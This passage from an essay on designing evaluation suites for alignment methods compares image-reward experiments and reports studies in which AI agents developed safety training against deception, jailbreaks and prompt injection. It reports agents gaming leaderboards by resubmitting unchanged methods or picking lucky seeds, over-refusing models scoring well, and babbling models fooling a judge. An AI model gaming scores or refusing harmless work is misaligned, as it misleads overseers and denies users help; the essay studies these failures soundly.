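The rank correlation between the aesthetic score and HPSv2 is −0.8. The two models with the highest aesthetic scores made similar images for every animal, regardless of the prompt. The model with the strongest penalty gained the least on the aesthetic score but ranked first on both other metrics.

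This does not contradict the agreement between toy rewards and preference models. PRDP with a weak penalty is the strongest optimizer in the table, and it might well rank first again if the reward were HPSv2.

### From 45 prompts to 100,000

The number of prompts can matter even when the reward stays the same. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues trained PRDP and DDPO on HPSv2, first with the 45 animal prompts and then with about 100,000 varied prompts. Both methods trained stably on the animal prompts, although PRDP reached higher scores. On the larger set, PRDP kept improving, but DDPO failed to raise the reward stably.

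They trace the failure to how DDPO evaluates images. When there are few prompts, it compares an image's reward with the average for that prompt. Suppose frog pictures average 0.30 and butterfly pictures average 0.20. A frog picture that scores 0.28 is below its prompt's average, and a butterfly picture that scores 0.24 is above its prompt's average, so DDPO makes the frog picture less probable and the butterfly picture more probable.

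DDPO can estimate a prompt's average reward only if the prompt comes up many times in training. In the large experiment, it drew 512 prompts in each of 1,000 rounds, so each prompt came up only about five times. DDPO therefore compared each image's reward with the average over all prompts. If that average is 0.25, the poor frog image now counts as a success and the good butterfly image as a failure.

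To test this explanation, Deng and colleagues reran DDPO on the 45 animal prompts, this time using the overall average. It became unstable, as it had with the large set. This is good evidence that the missing averages can cause the failure, though other differences between the two prompt sets may also contribute.

PRDP avoids the problem by learning from the difference in reward between two images for the same prompt. Taking the difference cancels whatever makes that prompt score high or low in general, just as comparing two methods on the same task cancels how easy the task is.

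PRDP outperformed DDPO on both sets, so the ranking carried over. But someone who had tested DDPO only on the small set of 45 animals would not have known that it would stop working on the larger one. DDPO might be fairly easy to fix, for example by generating several images for each prompt in a round, as PRDP already does with 64 prompts and eight images for each.

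## Whether gains on one benchmark carry over to others

People who train a model to score higher on one test usually hope it has improved at what the test is meant to measure. If it has, it should also do better on other tests of the same thing. To check, researchers raise one score and then measure another on the same model or images, without training on the second score. Whether method rankings carry over is a separate question, because each method is then trained again on the second score, and the two questions can have different answers. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, PRDP beat DDPO on both the aesthetic score and HPSv2, but PRDP's largest aesthetic gain came with a drop in HPSv2.

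A gain on benchmark k can have three sources:

g(k) = c + u(k) + ε(k)

Here c is improvement in the property that all the benchmarks are meant to measure, u(k) is improvement that only benchmark k rewards, such as a better fit to its format, and ε(k) is luck. Only c reliably carries over to other benchmarks. A researcher who tries many methods and keeps the one with the highest g(k) selects for all three. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed luck, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the methods' true value.

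### AI agents that develop safety training

The most detailed evidence comes from language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request).

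For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote down a method before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result to a shared leaderboard. The agents knew the names of the target benchmarks but never saw the questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model. They proposed 1,601 methods across all runs.

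Chen and colleagues measure progress by the share of headroom closed, where headroom is the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If a model resists 60 percent of attacks before training and 70 percent afterwards, it has gained 10 of the 40 percentage points available, or 25 percent of the headroom. A negative percentage means that training made the model worse.

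When several benchmarks count, the agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. The score is zero if performance on any benchmark fails to improve, so a large gain on one benchmark cannot make up for a failure on another.

### Training against a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether several benchmarks were necessary by giving one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9 percent and 2.0 percent on two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the agents had not optimized for. The ordinary average of the three figures is 20.3 percent, which looks respectable, but the score under the geometric mean rule is zero.

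They then ran a larger experiment on jailbreaks, with three teams of eight agents. Each team optimized one benchmark, and all of them trained the same model, Phi-4-mini. Together the teams trained and scored 453 methods, of which 405 passed the checks for lost capabilities and excessive refusals. These are the shares of headroom that the median agent's best method closed on its own team's benchmark:

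| Benchmark optimized | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not optimized, and very little of the large gains carried over. Each winner improved on one of these benchmarks and got worse on the other two, and its average score stayed within 0.03 of the untrained model's. This is a difference in raw score, so it is not directly comparable with the percentages in the table.

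A single jailbreak benchmark also rewards a model for refusing everything. On HarmBench, methods that failed the check for excessive refusals closed 80.1 percent of the headroom, compared with 28.6 percent for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 percent. Anyone who looked only at the jailbreak score would have chosen a model that complied with just 6 percent of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58 percent.

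### Training against several benchmarks

In the main experiment, the agents optimized scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure, which Chen and colleagues chose to differ in their sources, attacks or forms of conversation. Chen and colleagues then tested the top method for each failure on a benchmark that the agents had never seen or heard of. The models trained with these methods beat the untrained model on all ten. If each method had been as likely to hurt as to help, the chance of ten successes out of ten would be about one in a thousand.

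Jailbreaks allow a fairly direct comparison. The agents in the main experiment also trained Phi-4-mini, optimizing its scores on HarmBench and two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench together. The resulting method improved the score on StrongREJECT, the unseen benchmark in this case.

The equation for g(k) suggests why using varied benchmarks helps. A trick that suits one benchmark's format adds to u(k) for that benchmark but probably not for the others, and luck on one set of questions is mostly independent of luck on another. An improvement in c, however, raises every score. The geometric mean strengthens the effect of variety because a method has to make some progress on every benchmark.

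Still, progress can be uneven among benchmarks for the same failure. Chen and colleagues had the agents try to raise scores on two sycophancy benchmarks, one about feedback on users' work and the other about personal disputes. When the agents were limited to ordinary fine-tuning on public examples, the best method closed 41.0 percent of the headroom on the first benchmark but only 1.5 percent on the second. When they could use any kind of training, the best method closed 67.7 percent on the first and 33.3 percent on the second.

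#### How different the unseen tests were

An unseen benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents optimized. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, as different mechanisms, though both are deception. They therefore tested a method for reducing lying under pressure on new incentives to lie, but not on instructions to lie. This is a sensible test of whether a method works beyond its original questions, but it doesn't show whether the method reduces deception in general.

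For two failures, the unseen questions came from benchmarks that the agents had partly optimized. The power-seeking test used new games from the same collection of text adventures, and the privacy test used the part of a legal benchmark that covers European data-protection law. The prompt injection test was the least similar to what the agents had optimized, moving from text-based attacks to an agent that uses software tools.

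#### Losses on other abilities

With these methods, scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, also fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the automatic check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, but drops in all ten cases are hard to explain by chance. Following instructions is a large part of what users want from a model, so a gain in safety can carry over to new safety tests while the model becomes less useful in other ways.

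A similar conflict appeared when twelve agents spent a week training a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, to behave better on ten safety measures at once. Improving one measure rarely made another significantly worse, but 69 of the 73 rejected versions refused harmless requests too readily. Those 69 included the highest-scoring version, which had improved more than the accepted winner on nine of the ten measures.

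### Audit scores along the leaderboard

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI model invents situations and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

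These audits cover only one selected method per failure. To find out whether a higher place on the leaderboard predicts safer behavior, Chen and colleagues audited four methods for deception and four for prompt injection, with 100 conversations each. They chose them from methods that had improved every benchmark and passed the capability check:

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
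|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the top method gained 6.6 points over the untrained model, and the middle method gained 6.2. For deception, the top and middle methods differ by much less than the margin of error, which is about 0.6 points for each. The bottom method for deception made the model significantly worse in the audit, although it had slightly improved the model's scores on every benchmark.

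Chen and colleagues offer three possible readings:

- The benchmarks may have a ceiling. Once a method satisfies them, higher scores may no longer correspond to anything in the audit.
- The models may have a limit. A small model trained for 30 minutes may not be able to behave much more safely without losing other abilities.
- The returns may be steady but logarithmic. If each doubling of the benchmark score improves the audit by the same amount, going from 5 to 10 percent of headroom helps as much as going from 20 to 40 percent.

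They call this "a question rather than a result", which is fair with only four methods per failure. Under one reading, the benchmarks have a ceiling, and adding different ones should improve the audit scores. Under another, the limit is in the models, which would need to be larger or trained for longer. None of the readings involves the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues found under heavy optimization, and the audits show no clear sign of such a decline.

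Another experiment suggests that methods with similar benchmark scores can behave differently in an audit. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for methods to address two failures, power seeking and sycophancy, but accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. For power seeking, the new winner matched the original one on the benchmarks and was far safer in the audit. For sycophancy, the new winner beat the original on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. They ran only one new search per failure, so the direction of these differences could easily be luck, but their size is a reason to be cautious about small leads on the leaderboard.

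### From one image-preference metric to another

For images, gains carry over if a picture chosen for one preference model also scores well on others. In *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, Kim and Mills (2026) trained three small networks to predict an image's HPSv2 score before it is generated, using only the prompt and the starting noise. The networks rate 100 noises for each prompt, and the image model generates a picture from the one with the best predicted score.

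Kim and Mills compared these pictures with ordinary ones from the image model SDXL on 100 prompts. The table gives the number of prompts on which the chosen picture scored higher:

| Preference model | Weakest network | Strongest network |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 52 | 58 |
| HPSv3 | 54 | 61 |
| PickScore | 50 | 56 |
| ImageReward | 39 | 43 |
| All four | 12 | 16 |

ImageReward gave the ordinary picture the higher score on most prompts, and only 12 to 16 prompts improved on all four measures. For the prompt "Four dogs on the street", two of the networks led to pictures with four dogs. HPSv2 and HPSv3 scored these highest, but ImageReward scored one of them below every other picture, including the ordinary one. PickScore scored a picture with three dogs highest. Ba and colleagues likewise warn that models of human preference "may yield conflicting signals".

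These results are only weak evidence against transfer, because HPSv2 itself improved little. Choosing noise at random would improve HPSv2 on about 50 of the 100 prompts, and the strongest network improved it on 58. ImageReward was more likely to improve when HPSv2 did. With the strongest network, ImageReward rose on 30 of the 58 prompts where HPSv2 rose (52 percent) and on 13 of the other 42 (31 percent).

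Kim and Mills also compared all three networks with the same 100 ordinary pictures. If those pictures happened to score well on ImageReward, all three networks would look bad by comparison. A larger test with 3,200 prompts, four image models and networks trained on HPSv2 had more favorable results. The average HPSv2 score rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of network and image model, and the average ImageReward score rose in 8. SDXL was the only image model for which the average ImageReward score fell with most of the networks.

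Average scores can therefore improve on several preference models even though many individual pictures score worse on at least one. Someone who wants a single picture may care more about those declines than about the average. No people rated the pictures, so the study cannot show which preference model was right when the models disagreed.

### Repeating a method on new data

Researchers can also take a method developed on one dataset and repeat the whole process, including training, on another. An Anthropic project did this with methods for weak-to-strong supervision, which use a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

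In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model on a much smaller model's imperfect answers. The strong model had to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than the smaller one and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers.

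Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, but they could submit predictions without limit and see the score each time, so they were in effect developing their methods on the test set. Some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best.

A stronger test was to apply the methods to mathematics and coding, where the strong model has to judge whether an answer is correct. Wen and colleagues could adjust a method's settings but not its components. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still twice the result of the best method tuned by people. Another leading method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied on the strong model's ability before training,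 which was much weaker for judging code.

A test on a larger model was less successful. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this test used the "most effective" method, but the technical report describes a different one, which had reached 0.78 on the chat data. The test therefore does not show that the method that reached 0.97 fails on large models. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the model's existing knowledge poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between responses.

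The results in mathematics are much better than one would expect from the single-benchmark experiments on jailbreaks. This may be partly because Wen and colleagues trained a new model for each dataset, so the method could learn from mathematical examples, whereas Chen and colleagues tested a model that had already finished training. Two methods are too few to show how often such transfer succeeds.

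Wen and colleagues also report that tricks exploiting patterns in a dataset still worked on unseen tests with harder problems, because those tests had the same patterns. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so the strong model did not need its teacher. In coding, an agent grouped the solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often right. Wen and colleagues recommend developing methods on several datasets and then testing them on entirely new ones.

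### What this means for toy rewards

Researchers built HarmBench and StrongREJECT to measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, yet in these experiments a large gain on one of them alone did not reliably improve scores on the other safety benchmarks. Brightness has no similar connection to what users want, so a gain in brightness alone is very weak evidence that pictures have improved in any other respect.

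But none of these studies included a toy reward, so they can't show how often a gain on a toy reward would carry over. Nor do they refute the usual defense of toy rewards, which is about methods rather than the resulting models. When Black and colleagues compared algorithms on file size and then on aesthetic quality, they retrained the image model for each reward. This is closer to repeating a weak-to-strong method on mathematics than to testing a finished model on an unseen jailbreak benchmark. The studies also don't contradict the agreement between rankings in AlpacaFarm and the health-record study.

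The experiments suggest that developing a method on a toy reward is riskier than only testing it there. Takakura and colleagues applied guidance early in denoising for blueness and late for the preference models. If they had developed their method on blueness alone, they might have always applied guidance early, and the method's lead could have shrunk or disappeared on PickScore. An agent that tries 150 variants is especially likely to overfit a method to one reward in this way, but a person who spends months adjusting the method can do so too.

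Developing a method on several toy rewards, such as brightness, file size and symmetry, should reduce the risk that it relies on a trick suited to only one of them, but it would not bring the method any closer to human intent.

Reweighting a benchmark's questions can sometimes make it more useful. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models with at least 70 billion parameters by their scores on five capability benchmarks. The rank correlation with a reward model's ranking for helpfulness was only 0.15. Giving more weight to the questions that best predicted the reward model's ranking of smaller models raised it to 0.71. This works only if some of the questions carry information about the target.

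Safety benchmarks are also imperfect measures of the target. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot safely put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they must judge its alignment from substitutes. They also warn that several pieces of evidence may share the same errors, just as raters may share a misconception. In Chen and colleagues' audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both questioned the models and judged their answers, so any kind of deception it neither provokes nor recognizes would not affect the scores.

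## What an evaluation suite would need to show

An evaluation suite is the set of prompts, scores and procedures that researchers use to compare methods. If a suite is meant to rank alignment methods, its designers have to show that higher-ranked methods produce outputs closer to what people want. Benchmark papers often lack this kind of evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4 percent of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 53.4 percent figure is probably generous, because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. When two experts reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately (κ = 0.52), so these percentages are approximate.

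Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) report a smaller audit, of alignment benchmarks, in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. Two outside coders gave 16 benchmarks 0, 1 or 2 points for each of eight features of the interaction between a user and a model. All 16 scored 0 on verification support, so none tests whether a model helps users check its answers. Fifteen scored 0 on steerability, the user's control over how the model reaches an answer. The coders agreed closely (κ = 0.87), but the features came from research on human-computer interaction, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that another field would have produced a different audit. A score of 0 shows only that a benchmark leaves a feature out, which is a fault only if someone draws conclusions about that feature from the benchmark.

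These surveys and the experiments with toy rewards, preference models and safety benchmarks suggest eight requirements:

1. The designers state what they want to measure and what they will conclude from it.
2. Toy rewards appear separately, as checks on the optimizer.
3. The other rewards depend on the prompt.
4. Methods optimize one measure and researchers score them on another, including fresh human judgements.
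5. The results preserve disagreement between raters.
6. Methods have equal compute and depart equally far from the original model, and the results show whole curves.
7. Degenerate outputs, such as a blank image, score badly.
8. A published study reports how well the cheap scores agree with the criterion, and researchers repeat it as models change.

### A stated construct and claim

"Method A improves alignment" is too vague to test. A testable version might be "On Stable Diffusion, for short prompts written by hobbyists, the person who wrote the prompt prefers method A's image to method B's when both methods use the same amount of compute." This specifies the model, the users, the comparison and the compute limit, so a reader can tell what evidence it needs. Stating such a claim is the first step in Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure, in which researchers narrow the claim later if the evidence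 falls short.

Before running the experiment, researchers can check their claim by writing down a result that would contradict it. If they can't think of one, they need a more precise claim. This takes perhaps an hour, but it limits the paper to claims that the experiment tests.

The claim should also cover the software around the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a deployed system's behavior as

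B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the surrounding software and instructions, and C is the context of use. They tested three language models under four sets of instructions, with 180 conversations in total. Instructions to help users verify answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for verification support from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. A test of the model alone would not have revealed this difference. Image tools may similarly rewrite prompts, offer four pictures at once or let users ask for changes. A comparison of single images does not show which method works best in such a tool.

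Researchers also need to say where their prompts came from. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 27.0 percent relied at least partly on whatever data was at hand, and 17.1 percent used random sampling. Dubois and colleagues could not publish the real requests from users of their public demo, so they combined instructions from five public collections to approximate those requests, then checked that systems ranked similarly on both sets.

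Real prompts are not enough to make a test realistic. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two models and vote, received 4 of 16 possible points in the 2026 audit. Arena-Hard, which uses prompts selected from Chatbot Arena, received 1.

### Toy rewards in a table of their own

A suite can include brightness and file size because they are useful for testing optimizers, which is how Black and colleagues used file size. But it should not average them with scores meant to reflect human intent, because extra brightness could then make up for ignoring the prompt. With the geometric mean that Chen and colleagues use, a method that leaves brightness unchanged would get an overall score of zero, even if nobody had asked for brighter pictures.

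A separate table labeled "optimizer checks" avoids both problems. It should give results in natural units, such as bytes, so that readers do not have to work them out from a formula. Readers can check whether the paper wrongly relies on toy rewards to support its claim about users by setting this table aside and seeing what evidence remains. The only drawback of the separation is a less impressive headline figure.

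A few toy rewards are enough if they test different abilities. Gusev and Zaytsev tested a rule for choosing benchmark datasets by repeatedly adding the one least similar to those already chosen. For toy rewards, this rule would add symmetry before blueness to a suite that already had brightness, because symmetry tests control over layout. The rule worked better than random choice for time series and a collection of language tasks, but made little difference for recommender systems. Methods may therefore still rank the same on rewards that look dissimilar.

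### Rewards that depend on the prompt

Shuffling the prompts shows whether a reward depends on them. Researchers score each image once with its own prompt and once with another chosen at random. Rewards based on brightness or file size give the same score both times, while a useful reward should nearly always give the right prompt the higher score. The test requires one more round of scoring and no new images. A harder version swaps in a prompt that differs in one detail, such as the number of dogs.

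Toy rewards can also be made to depend on the prompt. Let b(x) be an image's brightness and b*(c) the brightness that suits the prompt c. The reward could be

−|b(x) − b*(c)|

If b* is 0.2 for "a candlelit room" and 0.8 for "a snowfield at noon", a white image scores −0.8 on the first prompt and −0.2 on the second. A program can still compute the reward exactly, but someone has to choose b* for each prompt. The reward is still a poor measure of what people want, because a plain gray image with brightness 0.5 scores −0.3 on both prompts without showing a candle or any snow.

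Prompts that conflict with a toy reward are also useful. For example, *MIRA*'s prompts for black animals conflict with a reward for brightness. A suite could have people or a separate model count how many of the animals are still black after a method has raised brightness.

### Scoring on a measure that the method did not optimize

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* separates optimizing from scoring by reserving three measures for the final test. A suite can extend this by optimizing each reward in turn and scoring the results on all of them. The diagonal of the resulting grid shows how well a method optimizes each reward, and the remaining cells show how this affects the other rewards. Scoring images takes far less compute than generating them, so a grid of five rewards takes little more compute than the five optimization runs.

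A measure stops being independent once researchers use it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used their unseen benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to audit, so they call it a validation set. Nobody used the audit results to choose a method, so the audits served as the final test.

Their AI agents showed why whoever develops a method must not have access to the final test. A monitor found cheating in the work on 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score through random variation. People who tune a method against a noisy benchmark can do the same thing unintentionally.

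The human judgements should be new, and the raters should not know which method made which image. The human study in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* was much weaker than its automatic tests. One of the paper's authors made one comparison for each of 30 prompts. Without ties, a method would need to win 21 of the 30 comparisons to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. An author may also recognize the images.

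Dubois and colleagues paid $6 for 1,000 simulated comparisons and put the price of human comparisons at 50 times as much, or about $300. At that price, three human judgements on each of 400 prompts would cost about $360. This was a 2023 price for comparing text, and current prices for images will differ, but most research groups could afford a cost of this order.

### Results that preserve disagreement

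If method A wins 60 percent of comparisons, every rater may prefer it on 60 percent of prompts, or 60 percent of raters may prefer it on every prompt. In the second case, a company could serve everyone better by offering both methods. The total is the same in both cases, so readers can only tell them apart if the researchers publish each judgement with an anonymous ID for the rater.

Bean and colleagues recommend describing the raters, looking for differences between groups and reporting the spread of subjective ratings. A suite could also repeat a tenth of the questions to measure how often raters contradict themselves. With five judgements on each of 400 prompts, this would add 200 comparisons to the original 2,000, at a cost of about $60 at AlpacaFarm's implied price. Each rater should judge at least a few dozen pairs, since it is hard to infer a person's taste from a handful of answers.

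Random errors in scoring are less of a problem than differences in taste. If a quarter of all judgements are reversed at random, a true win rate w becomes

0.75w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.25 + 0.5w

Randomly reversing a quarter of the judgments shrinks win rates of 60 and 70 percent to 55 and 60 percent, but keeps their order the same. For this reason, Dubois and colleagues added random reversals when training models but not when scoring them. When raters differ in taste, however, changing the mix of raters can change which method wins.

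### Equal compute, equal departure and whole curves

Researchers can measure compute in several ways. Black and colleagues plot reward against the number of reward queries because scoring is often the bottleneck in practice. Tang and colleagues measure time. They gave best-of-N sampling ten minutes per run, and it still did much worse than their own method, which reached high rewards within one minute with 15 denoising steps. This is more convincing than beating best-of-4, because best-of-N had more time than their method.

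A fair test of this kind would also have been practical for Ramesh and Mardani. Their slowest method, tree search, took less than a minute per image on one GPU. Best-of-80 would match the compute used by ε-greedy search, and it needs fewer than half as many network calls as tree search. If time is proportional to calls, 36 images would take less than 14 minutes for each reward.

Methods that use equal compute can depart from the original model by different amounts. By the formula that Beirami and colleagues analyzed, the upper bound on divergence for best-of-80 is about five times that for best-of-4. Other methods with the same number of calls may diverge more or less than these bounds. For images, exact divergence is often infeasible to compute, so researchers need substitutes, such as how well the images match the prompt and how much images made for the same prompt vary. They should measure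 both at every budget.

Plotting each method's results across a range of budgets guards against a lucky choice of a single budget. Ramesh and Mardani found that ε-greedy search did not improve steadily as they gave it more noise candidates, because the best choice at one step could lead to a worse final image. Tree search did improve steadily. The curves can also reveal overoptimization if people judge the results at more than one budget. A reasonable minimum is to score five budgets automatically and have people judge the lowest, middle and highest, which triples the cost of human judging compared with a single budget.

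The budget should also include effort spent on tuning. When Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 human researchers, each agent result was the best of about 150 scored methods, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. Papers that compare a carefully tuned new method with competing methods at their default settings have a milder form of the same problem, and few mention it.

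### Outputs that ought to fail

A suite should include a few outputs that no user would accept:

- a white image, a black image and a plain gray one
- the same attractive landscape for every prompt
- an image made for a different prompt
- for language models, a refusal of every request and a string of repeated words

A measure of alignment passes if all of these score below the original model's ordinary outputs. Toy rewards fail this test, since a white image gets the best possible brightness score and a black image scores better on blueness than the guided lion images from Takakura and colleagues. Rewards with this flaw are acceptable for checking an optimizer but not for measuring alignment.

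Learned judges can fail such tests too. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on ten safety measures at once, a model that produced only babble could look harmless because its output contained nothing the judge would flag. They added a rule that counts a response as degenerate if it has fewer than three words or if the number of different words is below 40 percent of the total. They rejected any model that produced significantly more degenerate responses than the untrained model. The rule needs no judge and takes almost no time to run.

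These checks find only crude faults. For example, a preference model that rejects a white image may still prefer over-saturated colors. Reading examples helps find subtler problems. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the responses showed the intended behavior. This takes a few hours per benchmark.

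### How many methods a validation study needs

Even with all of these measures in place, the suite may rank methods differently from people. To find out, researchers have to run many methods, collect both the suite's scores and human judgements, and report the correlation. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) does something similar for reward models. It introduces a benchmark with six tests, each for a different aspect of preference, and reports that scores on it correlate strongly with how well language models are aligned. There is no comparable study of toy rewards for image methods.

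The number of methods determines how much such a correlation is worth. To calculate an approximate 95 percent interval, one first transforms the observed correlation r:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n methods, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). One adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, then converts both limits back to correlations. For r = 0.8, z is 1.10. With six methods, the standard error is 0.58, so z lies between −0.03 and 2.23, and the correlation between −0.03 and 0.98. The same observed correlation of 0.8 becomes much more informative as the number of methods grows:

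| Number of methods | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.70 to 1.00 |
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 11 | 0.38 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 75 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

With six methods, we therefore can't rule out that the toy-reward score is unrelated to human judgement. With 20, we can, and a fairly strong relationship is likely. The formula is meant for ordinary correlations, and intervals for rank correlations are somewhat wider. A common adjustment for this reduces the lower end of the interval for 20 methods from 0.55 to 0.50.

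The table helps interpret several earlier results. In the deception audits by Chen and colleagues, the rank correlation between the four methods' leaderboard positions and their safety in the audit is 0.8, which is compatible with almost any true correlation. AlpacaFarm's correlation of 0.98 across 11 systems has an interval from 0.92 to 0.99. For the six models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation is 0.94 and the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.99. The correlation of 0.94 between compressibility and the preference models in Wu and colleagues' comparison of six methods has the same interval.

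#### What the interval leaves out

The calculation assumes that the methods are independent examples of the methods people might use. Twenty versions of one algorithm provide much less information than 20 different ones. Including several hopeless methods also makes it easy to get a high correlation, so a study should report separately how well the scores rank the best five or six methods.

Noise in the human judgements, by contrast, lowers the correlation between the benchmark score and the human ranking. If a repeat of the human study would correlate at only 0.7 with the original, even a perfect benchmark score could not be expected to correlate with the original at more than √0.7, or about 0.84. Researchers should therefore measure the reliability of the human ranking before attributing a low correlation to the benchmark.

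Replacing people with a reward model avoids this noise but can change the answer. The reweighted benchmark of Gutierrez and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.71 with one reward model's helpfulness ranking but only 0.33 with another's. They needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to learn good weights. Twenty models could be enough, but only if researchers knew in advance which to choose.

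#### Why the study needs repeating

A benchmark tends to lose validity as people use it. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers try to improve on a popular benchmark, the methods that survive are increasingly suited to that task. This can happen even if nobody cheats. New models also make new kinds of mistakes, which raters and reward models may not have seen before. Repeating the study would make sense whenever researchers move to a new generation of image models or the leading methods work differently from those in the last study.

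Comparing each of 20 methods with the original model on 400 prompts, with three judgements per prompt, takes 24,000 judgements, or about $7,200 at AlpacaFarm's implied price. If every method also runs for two hours on four graphics processors, as in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, each reward adds 160 processor hours.

### Four designs compared

None of these four studies set out to meet all eight requirements, and two of them concern language models. The table shows what each offers to someone who wants to use its results as evidence about human intent:

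| Requirement | Ramesh and Mardani | Takakura and colleagues | Dubois and colleagues (AlpacaFarm) | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | No: "generation quality" left undefined | Partly: exact formulas for toy rewards | Yes: rankings should match human ones | Yes: one specific behavior per failure |
| Toy rewards kept separate | No: used as evidence of quality | Partly: separate scores, equal status | No toy rewards | No toy rewards |
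| Rewards depend on prompt | Two of four | Two of four | Yes | Yes |
| Independent scoring | No | Partly: prompt match in one experiment | Yes: human judges | Partly: unseen tests, no human judges |
| Disagreement preserved | No raters | No raters | Partly: varied raters, one win rate | No: a single AI judge in audits |
| Equal compute and departure, whole curves | No: 18 to 3,888 calls on EDM | Partly: drift check in one experiment | Partly: curves, but unequal compute | Partly: equal training time |
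| Degenerate outputs fail | No: white image wins | No: black image beats guided lion | Partly: an untuned model as a weak baseline | Yes: refusals and babble rejected |
| Validation study | No | No | Yes: 11 systems, once | Partly: four methods for each of two failures |

Adding up the answers would be misleading, because some requirements matter more than others. AlpacaFarm is the only design that checks its cheap ranking of methods against a ranking based on human judgments, and that check matters more than meeting all the other requirements. But its evidence comes from fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023, and the same correlation may not hold for current models.

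Chen and colleagues protect best against degenerate outputs and overfitting. Their main weakness is that they rely on AI judges. A few hundred human ratings of the audit conversations would show how serious this weakness is.

The two image studies could improve quickly. Within a day, Ramesh and Mardani could add scores on the other rewards, a white image, and best-of-80. Takakura and colleagues have 32 images per method for each prompt and reward, so they could show people pairs of images without generating more. Only the validation study would require a much larger set of methods.

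### The objection from cost

Stating the claim, separating the toy rewards, shuffling prompts and testing blank images cost almost nothing, even for a small laboratory with a few graphics processors. Human judgement is the main expense. A laboratory with no budget for raters may reasonably object that strict requirements would leave the field to large companies, but a staged design can reduce how much human judgement it needs.

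Suppose a laboratory has 20 methods or variants. It first tests all of them on three dissimilar toy rewards with equal compute, and drops those that cannot beat best-of-N on any of the three. It then tests the rest on prompt-dependent preference models, scoring each on measures it did not optimize, and keeps the best three. Finally, people compare these three with one another and with one method drawn at random from those already dropped.

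Comparing four methods in all six pairs, with 200 prompts per pair and three judgements per prompt, would take 3,600 judgements and cost $1,080 at AlpacaFarm's implied price of $0.30 per judgement. Comparing all 20 methods this way would take 114,000 judgements and cost $34,200. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, so a single idea could cost them $1,200, more than the whole human stage for four methods.

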